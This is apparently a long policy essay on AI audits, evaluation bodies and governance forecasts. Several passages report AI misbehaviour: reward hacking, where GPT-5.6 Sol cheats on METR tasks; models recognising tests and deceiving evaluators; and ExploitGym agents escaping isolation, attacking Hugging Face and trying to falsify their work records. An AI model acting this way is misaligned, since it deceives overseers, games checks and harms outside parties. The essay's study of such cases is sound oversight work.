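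Most evaluators could then use a model only as an ordinary customer would, by typing prompts and reading the replies. A few government teams had seen more, such as internal documents or the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Evaluators usually tested a system only once, and developers often updated it without inviting them back. Developers sometimes didn't name the evaluators they had used, which made it hard to ask those evaluators about their methods.

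The proposal divides audits into four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much confidence an outsider can place in them.

| Level | What the auditors do | Is it feasible? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assess particular systems, relying heavily on what the company provides | Yes; it matches the best current practice |
| 2 | See more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
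| 3 | Take still less for granted and examine the full range of systems, internal processes and risks | Not yet |
| 4 | Gather enough evidence to rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet |

Suppose a developer claims that only a few employees can access its most dangerous model. At level 1, an auditor might read the company's description of its controls and question the people who wrote it. At level 2, the auditor might also inspect access records and interview staff the company had not picked. At level 4, the auditor would have to detect whether the company had edited the records or was running a second copy of the model on undisclosed computers, and nobody yet has a reliable way to do that.

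Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 audits as the starting point for all frontier developers. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first such audits, so even their minimum standard was rare when they wrote.

An audit should cover four kinds of risk:

- people misusing a model on purpose, such as for a cyber-attack
- a model behaving in ways that nobody intended
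- theft of, or tampering with, a model or users' data
- harm that develops through people's use of AI, such as emotional dependence

An audit should also cover the whole company, because a model can do damage before the developer releases it, and an auditor who tested only public products would miss this.

The proposal is for private auditors under public supervision, on the grounds that governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and that putting all the auditing in one official body would concentrate too much power. The troubles at CAISI since then are good evidence for the second concern. An administration could stop a public tester from publishing, but would find it harder to silence a dozen private ones. AISI has hired well, however, so the difficulty of recruiting may have more to do with pay and purpose than with government as such.

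Private auditors are paid by the companies they judge, a problem familiar from accounting. The proposal's remedies include compulsory disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before auditors can move to a company they have audited, and a supervisory body like the one Congress created for accountants after Enron. The proposal would also have governments require audits of the AI they buy. That could give AI companies a strong incentive to be audited, much as codes calling for tested equipment in many cities gave makers of electrical goods a strong incentive to have their products tested.

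The shortage of auditors is a more immediate obstacle. Brundage and colleagues list increasing the supply quickly, without lowering quality, among the four most urgent challenges. Several of these researchers work for METR, Apollo Research or UL Solutions, the commercial arm of Underwriters Laboratories, and would benefit from more auditing. Their description of current practice is still convincing because it is unflattering to both evaluators and developers.

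### What the law requires, and from when

American states have begun to write duties for frontier developers while Congress has not.

| Law | Main duties relevant to evaluation | In force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the riskiest models, reduce the dangers and report serious incidents | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety plan, and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | January 2026 |
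| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety plan, and report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Undergo annual audits | Audits from 2028 |

The states' laws differ from the EU's AI Act, which lets officials examine the model themselves. California's law relies mainly on making companies disclose what they do and doesn't require an outside audit. A developer with a thorough plan and a dangerous model could comply with a disclosure law for some time before anyone outside noticed the danger.

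Rules also differ in which risks they cover. Brundage and colleagues compared the California and New York laws with the EU's code of practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. The code fully covered misuse, unintended behaviour and information security. The two state laws fully covered only information security, and neither dealt with harms such as emotional dependence.

California lawmakers also proposed rules for auditors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors register with the state and follow rules on conflicts of interest. Neither bill, in that form, would have required developers to have an audit. Such rules would be most useful alongside a law that makes audits compulsory, like Illinois's, because an auditor who is incompetent or too close to the developer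 could give false assurance.

Congress may act in 2027. Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to rework the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill. The new version would expand incident reporting, override only weaker state laws, and require audits and disclosure when a company uses AI to build new models with little human involvement.

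Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds that members of both parties support mandatory safety frameworks for frontier developers, but that the scope and timing of any law are uncertain. The Democrats will hold about 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, well short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a presidential veto. The bill's original Republican co-author had not yet accepted the changes.

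### The White House Accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
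2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives reports from both.

This is a sensible design, and its third and fourth layers resemble what American law has required for company accounts since 2002. But nobody can enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". The government appoints no auditor and prescribes no testing method, so each company can choose its own. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the White House meeting but did not sign. The text allows for its measures to become law later.

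The companies that signed the accord agreed to some deadlines on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the January date. If they keep to these dates, external auditors will be at work more than a year before the Illinois audits begin.

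That speed is the main advantage of a voluntary agreement, though four weeks is very little time to choose an auditor for a new kind of audit. The main disadvantage is that a company can withdraw when its promise becomes burdensome, as Anthropic did with its pledge on training in February 2026.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside it. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Embedded evaluators could watch decisions as a company makes them, so level 2 should be easier to reach than with a short test before release. But each company would still choose its evaluators and could ask them to leave, so the arrangement scores no more than 1 for independence.

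The White House has set up a temporary task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to recommend federal action, including how companies should report hacks. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force has told AI companies to report incidents. A company that ignores it risks displeasing the president, which may be a deterrent, but a court would have no standard to apply.

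### Early laws and lost powers

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, 20 months after the release of ChatGPT. Of the seven older industries, only nuclear power and private spaceflight got their first national safety statute sooner, and the median wait was 7 years. Counted from 2020, when OpenAI began selling access to an earlier model, the EU's wait was about two years longer but still shorter than the median.

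This lead is partly due to choosing the fastest government for the comparison. Britain and the United States still have no national safety statute for frontier AI, four years after ChatGPT's release. The United States took 12 years to pass one for aviation and 31 for steamboats, so four years is not slow by historical standards.

No Western country has a separate national AI regulator with the power to punish companies and no duty to promote the industry. The EU AI Office has that power but also promotes AI. A forecaster could count California's attorney general as one at state level, since the office enforces SB 53 and has no duty to help AI companies. But it is a general law-enforcement body and would have to borrow or hire people who could test a model.

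The US government has already lost some of its authority over AI developers. In October 2023 President Biden used emergency economic powers to order developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training plans and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. A president can cancel an executive order as quickly as issue one, so a forecaster who had recorded this order as a milestone would have had to remove it, as with aviation's short-lived Air Safety Board.

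## How well AI evaluators have performed so far

The best AI evaluators can now reconstruct a complicated accident within weeks, but they struggle to keep their tests up to date with the models. There are no reliable figures for AI harm per unit of use, so the effect of every evaluation body on harm is unknown. The table below uses the same 0 to 3 scale as before.

| Body | Competence | Effect on harm | Main reason for the competence score |
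|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | 2 | Unknown | Developers have fixed problems that its tests found |
| US centre (CAISSI, formerly CAISI) | 1–2 | Unknown | It found serious flaws in 2025 but has since lost two directors and stopped publishing its safety reports |
| EU AI Office | Unknown | Unknown | It has had enforcement powers for only four months |
| METR | 2 | Unknown | It has written tests and has investigated a major incident, but its best-known test ran short of hard tasks |
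| Apollo Research | 2 | Unknown | It found deception in a model, and the developer then changed the model |

No body scores 3 for competence, because AI has no equivalent of the 1994 study that compared crash-test scores with deaths on the road.

### The ceiling on METR's time horizon

METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It gives the same tasks to an AI model and estimates how the model's chance of success falls for tasks that take people longer. The model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model has an estimated 50% chance of completing.

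Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the estimate needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228. The number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but only five of those take 16 hours or more. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, it estimated a horizon of about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours.

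On 8 May, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it publishes the results, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The larger collection of tasks had lasted 14 weeks before the warning. Replacing the collection is slow because METR prefers to time people on each task, and each attempt at a 40-hour task takes a full working week.

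Cheating made the problem worse in June, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR (2026) therefore calculated Sol's horizon in three ways.

| How METR treated the cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent range |
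|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of these figures robust. It instead used the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. An outside evaluator therefore relied partly on the developer's own measurements.

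Critics also object to the way people use METR's chart. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the human times come from a small, biased sample and that the tasks are unlike real work. For example, a computer can mark every task, and mistakes carry a penalty in only a few. METR accepts much of the criticism of the tasks and has found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result.

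Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a similar case with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that the length of real tasks OpenAI's models could complete grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. These are good reasons not to use the chart to predict when AI will replace researchers, but they matter less for comparing one model with the next, since every model faces the same tasks.

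### Faulty tests and secret questions

SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of coding ability, had faulty marking. It has 500 problems that ask a model to repair real software, and automatic checks decide whether the repair works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of these, and so at least 16 per cent of the whole test, had checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which could make their scores too high.

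OpenAI had helped create this version in 2024 by paying software developers to remove faulty problems from an older one. Their careful screening still left many errors, and OpenAI took about 18 months to conclude that the test no longer measured coding ability well.

Keeping test questions secret is an obvious way to stop models from learning them in training. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* tests this approach in a simulated market with six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, news media, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers.

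The simulation runs for 40 rounds, each representing about a month:

1. Each company divides its budget between research, safety and its product.
2. The evaluator publishes test scores, and accidents sometimes happen.
3. Customers choose a company partly by its scores, the regulator may step in, and funders decide whom to back.
4. The companies adjust their plans, and the next round begins.

Every company has a true level in each of six abilities, such as reasoning, coding and safety. Participants can't see these levels, but the researchers can use them to measure the gap between a company's published score on a test and how well it serves the customers whose needs best match that test.

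The simulations compared five arrangements, from fully public tests to fully private ones. When language models made the decisions for the companies, regulator and funders, switching all 13 tests from public to private shrank the gap on ten and widened it on three. In runs that used simple fixed rules instead, the gap changed in the same direction on 12 of the 13 tests.

One of the three exceptions is a test of clinical reasoning. Its public version mainly rewards medical knowledge. In the simulation, the private version gives more credit for general reasoning, which the companies have already improved because other tests reward it. Their scores therefore rise without any added benefit to their customers. This pattern disappeared when the private questions rewarded exactly the same abilities as the public ones.

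This is useful as a warning to check what a secret test measures. It is weak evidence about real markets, because the researchers decided how the private questions would differ and have not tested the result on real leaderboards. The simulation also leaves out FDA-style licensing. The paper outlines experiments on audits and transparency laws but doesn't run them, and its comparison of evaluators with conflicts of interest is small, so it can't settle whether auditing AI companies would make their products safer.

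### Models that recognise a test

A good test can still mislead if the product behaves differently while being tested. Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers exposed this by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. An AI model may learn during training to recognise tests, even if nobody intended it to.

In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to break rules secretly. In their tests, the rate of secret rule-breaking by one model, o3, fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained models wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness reduced the rule-breaking. Some of the improvement could therefore disappear in ordinary use.

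METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment. It was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI had noticed this and shared examples, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. By the same reasoning, METR would worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to hide it. A clean test result is therefore only weak evidence of safety. METR thinks that distinguishing a model that behaves well from one that hides its misbehaviour requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which a short test before release doesn't provide.

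### Tests that reached real computers

In July 2026, a test of AI agents' hacking skills led to a real attack. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of exercises in breaking into software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

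The attack's main aim seems to have been to learn how the exercises were marked. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises were impossible to solve in the intended way, which led agents to look for ways to cheat and so contributed to a real break-in. The agents also wrongly believed that an automatic marker would read the records of their work, and some tried to falsify those records.

Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days after the main attack ended and four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI later said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. If it had recognised this as a near miss, it might have prevented the attack, much as the United crew's report might have saved TWA Flight 514 if other airlines had received it.

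Anthropic had similar failures. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. The earliest of these evaluations took place in April, so the public learned of it at least three months later. In August Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations. Outside evaluators need secure test systems as much as developers do, and a small organisation may find them harder to afford.

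These cases are evidence against the testers' competence. AI testers need a method that stays safe when something goes wrong, as steamboat inspectors had when they tested boilers with water instead of steam.

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. Sharing information about incidents ranked second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage. Planning for AI systems that attack the computers they run on ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness. Three of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells AI security tests and could profit from several of the recommendations. Even so, the events of that summer make sharing incident reports an easy priority to defend.

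### What the Hugging Face investigators could see

OpenAI let two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate the attack. They agreed on terms on 29 July, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and published their report on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. That is fast for an investigation of something so complicated. OpenAI didn't pay them for the investigation.

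The evaluators received 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of the intrusion. They then got a fuller set and checked it by tracing 100 randomly chosen messages back to the agents that wrote them. They found that the agents in their data had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages.

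OpenAI controlled much of the rest of the investigation, which covered seven agreed questions, one of them added by OpenAI. The investigators could not run the main model behind the attack. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and the investigators also changed some of the emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented. They reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

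Another difficulty was that many transcripts were far too long for a person to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. They used roughly $400,000 of computing, with free credits from OpenAI. Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, accounting for about 5 per cent of the agents. It made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and it often accepted the attacking agents' explanations uncritically. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them, but they could not have done the work in the time they had without it.

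The report describes well what the agents did and why they seem to have done it. Its scope excluded how training produced this behaviour and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate such root causes, with deep access to the developer's systems, and accepts that this could take weeks or months. An NTSB crash investigator would normally cover such questions and wouldn't need the manufacturer's permission to ask them.

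### Have outside findings changed a release?

Evaluators can change what developers do, even if nobody can measure the effect on harm. The clearest example is Apollo Research's evaluation of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Apollo found that the model deceived people at a high rate and advised Anthropic not to release it. Anthropic changed the training, partly because of Apollo's findings, and released a later version in May 2025. Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests, so it might have made the same changes without Apollo.

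Government testers have also prompted changes. In September 2025 OpenAI said it had fixed, within one business day, two security flaws that the American centre had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks online. Anthropic said it had restructured its safeguards because of a weakness found through its work with the American and British testers. These accounts are believable because they aren't flattering to the products. But they come from the developers, who can choose which findings to publicise.

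GPT-5.6 Sol is a less encouraging case. METR said it had no robust measurement of the model, and 13 days later OpenAI published the safety document for the launch. That document, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), rates Sol below OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR's conclusion was compatible with that rating, so it gave OpenAI no particular reason to wait, but a regulator who depended on METR's test would have had very little evidence to act on. OpenAI also had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

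A developer's own tests can have a larger effect. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a launch because of a bad result, but not that outside evaluators can make it do so. A company under more commercial pressure might also have decided differently.

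### How quickly evaluators are learning

The strongest evidence of rapid learning is METR's study of Anthropic in autumn 2026. Anthropic's early-warning threshold is the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that by then, Anthropic plans to be monitoring activity inside its own AI development and to have made its models harder to steal. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In August Anthropic reported that it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold.

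METR spent about 11 weeks checking how much Anthropic's AI development had sped up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It used internal data and interviews with staff, and took no payment. Its best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

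METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models as of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

METR could reach this conclusion partly because it had read a private version of Anthropic's report. The public version put the speed-up below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but accepted that the true figure might be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. An evaluator who could only prompt the finished model could not have found this discrepancy.

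Anthropic didn't dispute the main findings. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis and new safety measures within weeks. If those measures are stricter than what Anthropic had already planned, this would be a much clearer case of an outside evaluator influencing a developer.

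METR also published an update to its time-horizon test on 20 November, 28 weeks after the warning about the old ceiling (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. By contrast, the evaluators of computer operating systems had not caught up with the products they evaluated after 30 years.

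At that rate of doubling, the time horizon would have grown about three and a half times during those 28 weeks, so METR has to keep finding much harder tasks just to avoid another ceiling.

AI may not help evaluators much with writing new tests yet. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. This is evidence against the hope that evaluators can use AI to write tests as fast as developers improve their models. But the result depends on the staff's own judgment, and other people might have found some of the designs more useful.

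The strongest evidence against rapid learning comes from the same Anthropic study. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish conceded that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. The second reason is fair, since publishing the details might increase the danger METR was studying.

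Even so, outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on a question where researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain how to interpret the evidence. A regulator with a legal right to see the confidential records could check METR's reasoning without publishing them, as the FDA does when it reviews drug makers' trade secrets.

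## Forecasting AI governance from this record

Published forecasts of AI governance range from loose comparisons with earlier laws to exact probabilities, but few are precise enough to check later.

### AI law and data protection law

*Accountability in AI* (Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2021) judged that principles were turning into regulatory proposals about twice as fast for AI as they had for data protection. The paper based this on a handful of dates. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, issued data protection principles in 1980, and the EU adopted a directive in 1995. For AI, the OECD published principles in 2019, and the European Commission proposed a law in April 2021.

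On those dates alone, AI was about seven times as fast. Percy and colleagues settled on "twice" because the OECD might have been late to data protection and early to AI, but they don't show a calculation. They also compared a finished law with a proposal. The table below compares matching stages.

| Interval | Data protection | AI |
|---|---|---|
| OECD principles to EU law | 15 years | 5 years |
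| OECD principles to duties in force | 18 years | 6 years for general-purpose models, about 9 for high-risk systems |
| Commission's proposal to duties in force | 6 years (the 2018 regulation, GDPR) | 4 years for general-purpose models, about 7 for high-risk systems |

The judgement has held up well if time is counted from the OECD principles. But the National Law Review reported that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, which cover uses such as screening job applicants. They were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, and will now start in December 2027 and August 2028. They will therefore take slightly longer than GDPR did to go from proposal to compliance. A forecaster who treated the law's passage as the end point would have correctly predicted how fast it passed, but not when companies had to comply.

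### How late a test might notice a dangerous model

Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulated how long testers with limited money would take to notice that a model had crossed a threshold of ability. The simulation uses METR's data on how long people take to do the tasks that AI models complete:

1. The length of task that models can complete half the time doubles every 7 months from 2025 to 2030.
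2. Testing a model on a task costs twice as much when the task takes a person twice as long.
3. A full test runs from tasks that the model completes 90 per cent of the time to tasks that it completes 10 per cent of the time.
4. Testers who can't afford the full test drop the hardest tasks first.
5. The simulation repeats the test many times and records when each way of scoring it detects the crossing.

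Under these assumptions, about half the cost of a full test comes from the hardest tasks, those at least half as long as the longest one. A tester with half the money would lose these tasks, which are the most informative about a model's upper limit.

One scoring method, which adds up success rates and gives harder tasks more weight, detected the crossing late or never when the budget was reduced. METR's time-horizon method, which fits a curve to the results, detected it on time even with large budget cuts, so Bova recommended that method.

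But the simulated models follow the same kind of curve that METR's method fits, so the method can make up for the missing tasks. Real models may not follow that curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) warned in March that no task in the collection was longer than 30 hours and that the choice of tasks often made results uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. By May, the recommended method had run out of hard tasks.

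Models' ability has grown faster than the simulation assumed. The simulation's threshold is a task of about 291 hours, or seven working weeks. If the length of task that models can complete doubled every 7 months, starting from about one hour in early 2025, they would reach the threshold in late 2029. If it doubled every 3.6 months, starting from the one working week that the best models managed in November 2026, they would reach it in autumn 2027. That date is also uncertain, because *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the data do little to show which of several growth curves is right, and the curves lead to very different forecasts.

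### Will regulation keep up?

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that explores disagreements among experts, conducted with 29 European experts in mid-2024. In the first round, 81 per cent thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. This figure is the share of experts who held that view, not the probability of the outcome, and it could have been 100 per cent even if every expert had thought the outcome only slightly more likely than not.

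The researchers invited 203 people, but only two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry. They acknowledge that this mix may have produced more faith in formal regulation. The question also didn't define "keeping up". The EU's postponed duties fit the majority's expectation, but an optimist could point out that its rules for general-purpose models started on time.

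The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts about AI up to 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* that the experts agreed on almost nothing except that nobody is prepared to govern the AI that could be coming. This is another widely shared worry that nobody could score as a forecast.

### Forecasts with a date and a probability

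On Metaculus, a website where people forecast dated questions, *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* (2023) stood at 10 per cent in October 2024. Neither government required a licence by the deadline at the end of 2025. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* showed a 1 per cent chance that a federal law regulating AI would pass before 2026. No such law passed, but the forecast took little skill because less than a month remained.

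It is still an open question whether the United States will mandate safety checks on AI models before 20 January 2029. Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) shows that forecasters gave this a 35 per cent chance at the time. By November, the forecast had fallen to 25 per cent, according to Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025).

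*Will the U.S. have passed legislation that requires cybersecurity around AI models*, a question on the site, covers a narrower kind of law passed before 2030. In October 2024 the forecast was 83 per cent, from only 44 forecasters. Much of the gap between 83 and 25 per cent may come from the later deadline and from the presidential election held between the two forecasts.

In a survey that closed on 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25 per cent chance by 2028, 50 per cent by 2030 and 75 per cent by 2034 (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

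Two days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the suspension lasted nearly three weeks. The institute didn't count this case because the models were already on sale.

Soon afterwards, according to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026), OpenAI agreed to a White House request to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of customers, each approved by the government. If a request counts as a restriction, an event that the experts had given a 50% chance of happening by 2030 occurred within weeks.

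### An illustrative forecast of three milestones

The forecast below is an illustration. It runs from December 2026 and includes several judgement calls that another forecaster could fairly make differently. These are the milestones:

- **Audit:** a law requires a frontier developer to have an outside safety audit, and an auditor has completed one.
- **Power to stop a release:** an American public body, federal or state, can stop a frontier model's first release, directly or through a court, under a safety standard written into law.
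- **Less harm:** a study shows that oversight pushed some AI harm, per unit of use, below its earlier trend.

**Audit.** The seven older industries went a median of 7 years before their first safety statute. AI has gone 4 years since ChatGPT's release without a compulsory audit, so only the four industries that took longer than that are a fair guide. Half of those four had a statute within 12 years, which gives a starting date of 2034 for AI.

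The first adjustment brings this forward to 2028, because Illinois has already passed a law requiring annual audits from that year. The second allows for delay, because the EU postponed one set of AI duties (though it started another on time), Congress could override state laws, and auditors are scarce. The illustrative estimate is therefore a 70 per cent chance that the first Illinois audit is complete by the end of 2028.

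If that fails, the forecast assumes a 30 per cent chance in each later year, because other governments are preparing too. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes new California laws on audit standards and auditor registration, and a Virginia study of how to license auditors. Industry support also helps. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI endorsed a federal audit requirement. These assumptions put the chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2031 at about 90 per cent.

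**Power to stop a release.** The median wait for a separate regulator was 39 years, which gives 2061 for AI. This milestone is easier to reach because the body that can stop a release may also promote the industry. Counting such bodies would cut aviation's wait from 83 years to 12, but the median would still be 39 years because the FDA had no power to keep an unsafe drug off the market until 1938.

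The evidence is easier to compare as yearly chances. The older industries had about a 2 per cent chance of getting a separate regulator in any year. Metaculus' 25 per cent forecast for mandatory safety checks is equivalent to about 9 per cent a year, and the Forecasting Research Institute's forecast of 50 per cent by 2030 is equivalent to about 14 per cent a year.

The illustration uses 10 per cent. The higher figure includes Britain and the EU and concerns an actual restriction, which a government can impose without a proper law. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June order arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold, so the order doesn't meet the milestone.

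Several proposals would meet it. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill from one Democrat and one Republican that would have the National Security Agency review powerful models for 30 days before release, extendable by another 30. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations. Anthropic wants California's attorney general to be able to ask a court to block a dangerous model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*, reports that OpenAI's recommendations to the governor did not support such orders.

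The main obstacle is the president. His executive order of June 2026 ruled out mandatory licensing under its testing framework, and he can veto a federal bill until January 2029. A 10 per cent chance each year gives a median date of 2033 and an 80 per cent range of 2027 to 2048.

**Less harm.** Persuasive studies showing that a reform reduced harm usually come long after the reform. The study linking American crash-test scores to deaths appeared 15 years after the tests began, and the estimate of lives saved by faster drug reviews came 16 years after the fees that paid for them. The first AI audit is likely to be complete at the end of 2028, so a 15-year lag would put a similar study of AI governance in 2043.

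Two adjustments bring this illustrative date to 2041. The first subtracts five years because AI companies can record what their models do, and because researchers could assign auditors at random, as they did with Indian factories. The second adds three years because nobody yet has a reliable earlier trend to compare with. A quick experiment might give an answer by 2033, but the wait could last beyond 2060, since the effect of some much older safety regimes is still unknown.

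The evidence will almost certainly concern common harms, such as fraud or break-ins by AI agents. The same expert panel's median forecasts imply a chance of roughly 4 per cent a year, up to 2035, of an AI event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. If oversight halved that annual chance, the chance of ten years without such an event would rise only from about 66 to 82 per cent, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence that oversight had worked.

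A long decline in harm isn't enough either. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) claims that regulation and international protocols helped make aviation over 1,000 times safer, but better engines and aircraft helped too.

| Milestone | Date from history alone | Median after adjustments | 80 per cent range | Chance by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | 2034 | 2028 | 2028–2031 | 85% |
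| Power to stop a release | 2061 | 2033 | 2027–2048 | 34% |
| Less harm | 2043 | 2041 | 2033 to after 2060 | Under 5% |

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Changed assumption | Milestone | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's clock starts in 2020, not 2022 | Audit and power to stop | 2028 and 2033 | No change |
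| The chance that Illinois keeps to its date is 40%, not 70% | Audit | 2028 | 2029 |
| Only a federal audit law counts, at 9% a year | Audit | 2028 | 2034 |
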